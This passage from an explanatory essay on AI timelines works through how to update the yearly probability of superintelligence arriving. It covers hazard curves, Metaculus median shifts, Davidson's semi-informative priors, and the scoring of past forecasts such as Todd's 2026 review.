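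Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the extrapolations more broadly, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI at work. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the benchmark trends predict. The length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This weakens forecasts that rely on time horizons, but it is less of a problem for METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. That estimate could be right even if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, as long as they exaggerate by about the same amount each year.

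### Allowing for slowdowns

The AI Futures Project clarified in August 2026 that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for one, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The clarification could account for part of any change between the December and August figures.

A short slowdown lowers the chance of arrival within a window without ruling it out. Suppose all leading companies halted for three months, starting on the forecast date. A one-year window would then contain only nine months of progress. The calculated effect on the August forecasts for the Automated Coder is:

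| Forecaster | No halt | Three-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 40% | 28% |
| Halstead | 26% | 20% |
| Lifland | 13% | 8% |

A two-week halt would lower Kokotajlo's figure by less than 2 percentage points. A pause at one company would have even less effect if its competitors continued.

The reader then weights each case by its probability. With invented weights of 60% for no halt, 30% for a three-month halt and 10% for one that lasts all year, Kokotajlo's 40% becomes 32% and Lifland's 13% becomes about 10%. Proposals made in 2026 go much further than these halts. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the group's Plan A, as Sözcü describes it, would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

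The weights should also depend on how fast AI is progressing. Governments and companies are more likely to intervene if they can see superintelligence coming, as the AI Futures Project's reaction to METR's report suggests. Slowdowns would then be most common in the runs where superintelligence would otherwise arrive early. A forecast for a one-year window should therefore use the chance of a slowdown given that superintelligence would otherwise arrive within the year, which is probably higher than the overall chance. But fast progress could also leave less time to agree on a pause, which would make a slowdown less likely.

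## What years without arrival change and what they can test

Suppose that 1 January 2030 comes without superintelligence, and that the reference forecaster has learned nothing else since 2027. The forecast still has to change, because the probability on the first three years now belongs to the later ones. On the lognormal curve fitted to the reference forecast, F(3) is 17% and F(4) is 25%, so the chance for year 4 is

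(0.25 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 9.6%

This is more than four times the 2.2% that the same curve gave for year 1. The table repeats the calculation for other dates. (As before, all figures for the reference forecast and other invented forecasts are calculations.)

| Years passed without arrival | Chance for the next year | Median wait from then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 8.0 years |
| 1 | 6.9% | 7.2 years |
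| 3 | 9.6% | 7.0 years |
| 8 | 9.1% | 8.0 years |
| 16 | 7.3% | 10.1 years |

Restarting the same lognormal every January, with its median 8 years from the new date, is right only if each year's research leaves superintelligence as far away as before. That is a pessimistic claim about progress, and a forecaster who believes it should state it separately. Restarting also keeps the chance for the coming year at 2.2% forever. Eight years at 2.2% give a 16% chance of arrival, but the forecaster originally gave 50% for those eight years.

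The mistake is hard to notice because the median wait barely changes. A forecaster who says "about eight years" in both 2027 and 2035 has been consistent, yet the chance of arrival in the coming year has risen from 2.2% to 9.1%. Fitting a new lognormal to the 2035 median and 25th percentile would give 7.0%, so it is better to keep the original curve and condition it on no arrival before 2035.

Years without arrival also change a pooled forecast in a second way, by shifting the weights on its forecasters. Dora, Emil and Freya, the three invented forecasters with medians of 4, 8 and 32 years, started with equal weights. Four years without arrival count most against Dora, who gave arrival in those years a 50% chance. The weights become 22% for Dora, 34% for Emil and 44% for Freya, and the pooled chance of arrival in year 5 is 7.9%. An analyst who updated each curve but kept the weights equal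 would get 9.6%.

The same arithmetic raises the probability that superintelligence never arrives. If the reference forecaster started at 20%, that probability is 40% after eight years without arrival and 80% after sixteen, because only half and then a quarter of the original probability remains.

### Constant, rising and falling hazards

How the chance of arrival in the next year changes over time depends on the distribution family. The next table uses the same six fitted curves and assumes in each column that superintelligence has not yet arrived.

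| Family | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Weibull | 5.8% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Gamma | 5.5% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Normal, past removed | 3.9% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Log-logistic | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Lognormal | 2.2% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Under the exponential, the hazard is constant, so years without arrival leave the probability for the next few years unchanged. The hazard keeps rising under the normal and these versions of the Weibull and gamma. Under the lognormal and log-logistic, it rises for about five years and then falls. A falling hazard suits a forecaster who would conclude from a long wait that the problem is harder than it looked.

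Four of the families pass through 25% at year 4. Their chances for year 1 range from 2.2% to 5.8%, but those for year 4 range only from 7.7% to 9.6%. The choice of family therefore affects the coming year's probability less when an analyst updates an old forecast than when they fit a new one. The families' chances diverge again much later, when some hazards are rising and others are falling.

A more concrete argument for a later fall comes from Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines. He argued in March 2025 that computing power and research labour cannot keep growing at their present rates much beyond 2030. AI companies were more than quadrupling the computing power used for their largest training runs each year. Continuing for a few more years would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and then trillions, and would need a large share of US electricity and advanced chips in far greater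 numbers than manufacturers could easily supply. The research workforce would also have to keep doubling every one to three years. Todd estimated that if growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency fell to 50% a year, a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of two and a half.

On this view, either AI becomes good enough to help overcome those limits by about 2028–2032, or the yearly chance of a breakthrough drops. Todd thought the two outcomes were roughly equally likely, though he said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

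A forecaster can have a late median and still see a substantial chance of arrival next year. Consider a hypothetical forecast in which the chance of arrival is 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030 and 3% in every later year, given no arrival before that year. The median falls in late 2039. A constant hazard with the same median would give 5.2% for the first year, about half as much. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, the median moves to 2053 because the years with the highest chance have passed.

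The argument supports the direction of the change more strongly than its date. Money may run short later than Todd expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd noted that superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. More revenue can pay for a few more years of growth, although it does not immediately create more researchers or power stations. An analyst using this argument should test how much the answer changes if the fall comes in 2029, 2031 or 2034.

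### How far the Metaculus median moved, and why

Published medians move both because time passes and because forecasters learn something. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) makes it possible to roughly separate these two effects, though "weakly general" AI is a much lower bar than superintelligence. The table gives the site's combined forecast on five dates.

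| Date of forecast | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | December 2025 | 21 October 2027 | March 2032 | 32 months |
| 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | June 2030 | 20 months |
| 20 June 2026 | November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | not available | 23 August 2028 | not available | 25 months |
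| 26 October 2026 | September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | November 2029 | 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Some of that shift doesn't imply a loss of confidence in fast progress. Nearly eleven months had passed without weakly general AI, so any forecaster who had put probability on those months had to move it to later dates. If the August curve was a lognormal with σ = 1, those months held 28% of the probability, and removing them moves the median about 8 months later. Discouraging news would then account for the other 8 months.

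The August forecast was much wider than that. Its quartiles imply a σ of about 2.2 below the median and 1.6 above it. With those values, about 40% of the probability fell within the eleven months, and passing time alone would have moved the median about 25 months later, to May 2029. The median moved only 16 months, so the news between those dates must have favored earlier arrival. The choice of σ therefore affects whether the news appears to favor earlier or later arrival.

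By late October 2026 the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, nearly a year earlier than in July. Passing time could not have caused that change, because it can only push the median of a fixed forecast later. The October median was also close to the February 2025 median of 21 October 2027, even though 20 months had passed. Without any news, the median of the February curve would have moved to about October 2030. What forecasters learned in those 20 months therefore moved the median about three years earlier, which a chart of the two medians would not show.

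These calculations treat the combined forecast as if it came from one person. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so changes in who is forecasting also move the median. Some users probably leave old forecasts in place.

The October forecast contains a sign of this. Its 25th percentile was 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. More than a quarter of the probability therefore lay in the past. Some of it may come from people who think a system already meets the conditions and that Metaculus will eventually recognise it. If it is only stale probability, it has to go. Joining the published percentiles with straight lines puts about 27% before 26 October. Removing that moves the median to November 2028 and lowers the chance of arrival by 3 September 2027 from the published 50% to

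(0.50 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 31% (with unrounded inputs)

Anyone who takes a near-term probability from a published curve should first check how much of the curve lies before today. In June 2026, Metaculus gave 11 November as the 25th percentile, so a quarter of that curve would lie in the past within a few months.

Forecasts of a delay do not need this correction. On Metaculus, the median forecast of the delay between weak AGI and superintelligence fell from 42 months in February 2025 to 28 months in October 2026. That delay has not started, so all of the change reflects news or a different group of forecasters.

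One missed median can't show whether a forecast was poor, because a forecaster who gives 50% by 2026 also gives 50% to later dates. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that early date for the weak version of the question and October 2031 for a more demanding one. The demanding question's median had been mid-2057 a year before. In October 2026 it was November 2030, only about a year earlier than it had been three and a half years before.

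### Starting from a yearly chance

All the methods so far begin with dates and work out the chance for each year. It is also possible to begin with a chance for each year, and to let the history of failed attempts set it. The simplest version is *Laplace's rule of succession*. Treat every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume beforehand that every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance for the next trial is

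1 / (n + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calculates the chance of AGI arriving in 2022. If serious research began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, 65 years had passed without AGI by 2021, so the chance for 2022 was 1/67, or 1.5%.

The rule gives poor answers for the early years. At Dartmouth it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Its early answers also depend on what counts as a trial, and counting days instead of years would have given 50% for the first day. After 65 years the choice matters little, and counting either days or years gives about 1.5% for the next year.

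In 2021, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, replaced the 50% with a more believable starting point. His method needs a first-trial probability p, a start date, a definition of a trial, and a number of "virtual successes" v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

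v / (v/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case with p = 1/2 and v = 1. With p = 1/100 and v = 1, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200. With v = 10, they reduce it only to 1/110, because the forecaster started out surer of p.

Davidson mostly used v = 1, for which the chance of success within the next k trials has a simple form:

k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

If p is 1/300 and there were 65 failures by the end of 2020, the probability of arrival in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/380, or 4%. Laplace's rule gives 16/82, or 20%. Almost all of the difference comes from p, which Davidson considers the most important input and the hardest to settle.

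In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson chose p, the first-year chance of developing AGI, by comparing AGI with other things. He most trusted the comparison with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He thought such a technology should have at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 950. He based his upper limit partly on technologies that transformed work and society. He found only two good candidates in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, but allowed for faster technological progress in modern times. His preferred range for p was 1/1000 to 1/100.

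Counting each calendar year as a trial ignores the growth in effort. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as a trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher years and 15% with computing power. After weighting all three versions and giving 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

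He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. On his inputs, the probability of superintelligence by 2036 is therefore at most 8%.

Under the formula, each further year without AGI also lowers the chance for the next year only slightly. With p = 1/300, six more such years, up to 1 January 2027, reduce it from 1/365 to 1/371, or 0.27%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because 10 years remain instead of 16. Davidson similarly concludes that, in his framework, the failure to build AGI by 2020 makes it hard to justify more than 15% by 2036, but cannot by itself justify less than 5%. A lower figure requires other evidence or an initial expectation that AGI would be extremely hard.

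The framework deliberately leaves out how close current systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence might rule out AGI before about 2025 and so lower his near-term figures. Epoch AI also listed overly high near-term predictions as a weakness of the framework. But the omitted evidence now includes the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026 and METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace, and a forecaster who takes these seriously will put the probability of AGI in the next year well above 0.27%.

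Another of Davidson's assumptions is out of date. He projected that spending on computation would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stay level, but by early 2025 companies were already building data centres large enough for much more expensive training runs. In the version of his model that defines trials by computing power, the trials he expected by 2036 are happening years early, which shifts probability into the near term even if p is unchanged.

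The yearly-chance approach is most useful as a starting point for someone with no firm view about current AI systems. It also requires them to state by what factor the evidence since 2021 has raised the starting figure. Going from 0.27% for AGI to 2.2% for superintelligence means multiplying by at least eight, and by more once the delay between AGI and superintelligence is included.

### What a year without arrival can test

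Suppose one analyst fits the lognormal to the reference forecast and gives year 1 a 2.2% chance, while another fits the exponential and gives it 8.3%. The year passes without superintelligence. The first analyst had given this outcome 97.8% and the second 91.7%, so it favours the first by

0.978 / 0.917 = 1.07

A reader who thought the two equally credible should now give the first a 51.6% chance of being right, which is too small a change to settle the question in practice.

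Waiting longer does not help distinguish these two curves. The ratio peaks at 1.08 after two years and falls to exactly 1 after eight, because both analysts gave 50% to arrival by then. If they had instead given 2.2% and 8.3% for every year, the ratio would take about 36 years without arrival to reach 10 to 1. Even arrival in year 1 would favour the higher forecast by a factor of only 3.9.

A few years without arrival can count strongly only against forecasts that gave arrival in those years a high probability. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, range from a 35% to a 65% chance of expert-level AI (TED-AI) before 2028, depending on the author. If TED-AI has not arrived by then, and nobody has slowed development, the outcome will favour a sceptic who gave 5% over the author who gave 65% by a factor of 2.7, and over the author who gave 35% by a factor of 1.5. If governments or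 companies do impose a slowdown, the forecasts will remain untested.

Intermediate results can be more informative than a year without arrival. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says there had been reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by the time of writing. That hadn't happened, and it concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely.

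Suppose, for illustration, that the eight-hour result had a 50% chance of appearing on time if AGI was close and a 10% chance if it was not. Its absence then favours the slower view by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and its appearance would have favoured the faster view by a factor of 5. Such a signal is useful because both ratios are far from 1, although the reader has to trust the assumed link between the signal and AGI.

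Forecasters also have to notice such signals when they appear. Many people moved their timelines earlier after METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that they should have made many of those updates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about their own pace. Forecasters who wait for a famous report will have given too low a probability for the period between the first signals and the report.

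### Scoring nearer forecasts

The other way to test forecasters is to score them on questions that have already resolved. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage various narrow tasks. Patrick Levermore (2023) took the median forecast for each task and judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by early 2023. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to achieve nine by then, and it had achieved ten.

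He also calculated the experts' Brier score, which was 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would have given 0.25, and lower is better. Levermore then asked how they would have done if they had expected everything later or sooner by a factor of 1.5:

| Forecasts scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| All dates later by a factor of 1.5 | 0.26 |
| All dates sooner by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |

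This is fairly good evidence that the group had no large bias in either direction on these tasks. It is weaker evidence of skill, since 0.21 is not far below 0.25. Levermore had to judge some milestones subjectively, and revising two of them moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He could not count anything that laboratories had achieved in private.

Suppose the result did carry over to superintelligence, and showed that a forecaster's dates were right to within a factor of 1.5. Stretching the reference forecast by that factor gives a first-year chance of 0.8%, and compressing it gives 5.2%. So a track record that would reassure most people about a forecaster's median date still leaves the chance of arrival in the next year uncertain by more than a factor of six.

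Metaculus analysed its own record on AI in 2023. It scored yes/no questions with the Brier score. For questions about dates and quantities it used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which applies the same idea at every point of the curve:

∫ (F(x) − A(x))² dx

Here A(x) is 0 before the actual result and 1 from then on, and the question's range is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Type of question | Number resolved | Community Prediction | Uninformed baseline |
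|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Brier) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| Dates and quantities (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.172 |

Critics had called the yes/no results close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 60% predictions come true 60% of the time, gets mediocre scores on hard questions. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. The defence is fair, but it also shows that 64 questions can't establish much.

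The results for dates and quantities are more impressive, and Metaculus found that they were very unlikely to be due to luck. But one of its researchers said in the comments on the analysis that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. Overconfidence makes the forecast curves too narrow, which makes near-term probabilities too low, and CRPS penalizes this error only mildly.

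Other analyses disagree about the direction of any bias. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions found weak and inconclusive signs that Metaculus users expected progress to be too fast. Results since 2025 strongly suggest a bias toward expecting progress to be too slow.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from several groups, including the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

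| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |

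Todd's own forecasts for the first two were higher than most. He says that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Almost nobody predicted the progress in mathematics, though Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who did, citing his July 2025 prediction. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

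Todd is scoring his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, but he reports his failures in detail and gives specific reasons for them. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although on the curve that scores usually follow, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

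These misses are not independent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that some experts see them as one large correlated error. If all AI abilities advance together, a forecaster who is wrong about the overall pace will be wrong about all of them. Suppose a panel gave five results a 10% chance each, and all five happened. If the results were independent, the probability of this was 1 in 100,000, so the panel was either badly biased or extraordinarily unlucky. If either all five would happen or none would, the probability was 1 in 10, which could easily happen to a good forecaster.

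Other experts think superforecasters' usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting a little fails for AI. The better forecasts here came from people who trusted a general idea, such as the steady returns from more computing power. If the first explanation is right, progress might fall back towards what forecasters expected, but if this one is right, their near-term probabilities are still too low.

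### How much carries over to superintelligence

Being right about benchmarks is some evidence of being right about superintelligence, but the link differs between forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. For them, the 2026 results support their timelines as well as their benchmark forecasts. Others expect benchmarks to rise quickly but still have long timelines, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, and Eli Lifland. High scores don't count against Erdil's view, so testing it requires looking at how AI performs in ordinary work.

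The forecasting errors in Todd's comparison are largest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and smaller for the use of AI at work. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Superintelligence has to exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that are slow and hard to check, so a correction based on the errors in mathematics alone would be too strong.

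There is also little evidence that forecasting skill over one or two years extends to ten or twenty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, which tested people, not AI. Researchers rarely want to wait that long for a result. *Forecasting AI Progress* calls forecasting in this field extremely difficult, especially over longer periods. This matters less for a one-year window, but the arrival of superintelligence is unlike anything the forecasters have been scored on.

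A reader can still make a rough correction. Counting from August 2025, AI reached the task length the panel expected in about half the forecast time. If superintelligence also took half as long as in the reference forecast, the median would be 4 years and the first-year chance would be 8.9% instead of 2.2%. Someone who gives that faster timeline a 50% chance, and otherwise keeps the original curve, gets a first-year chance of 5.5%. This correction applies only to forecasts made before the 2026 results. Forecasters who have already moved their dates earlier because of those results would count the same evidence twice if they applied it.
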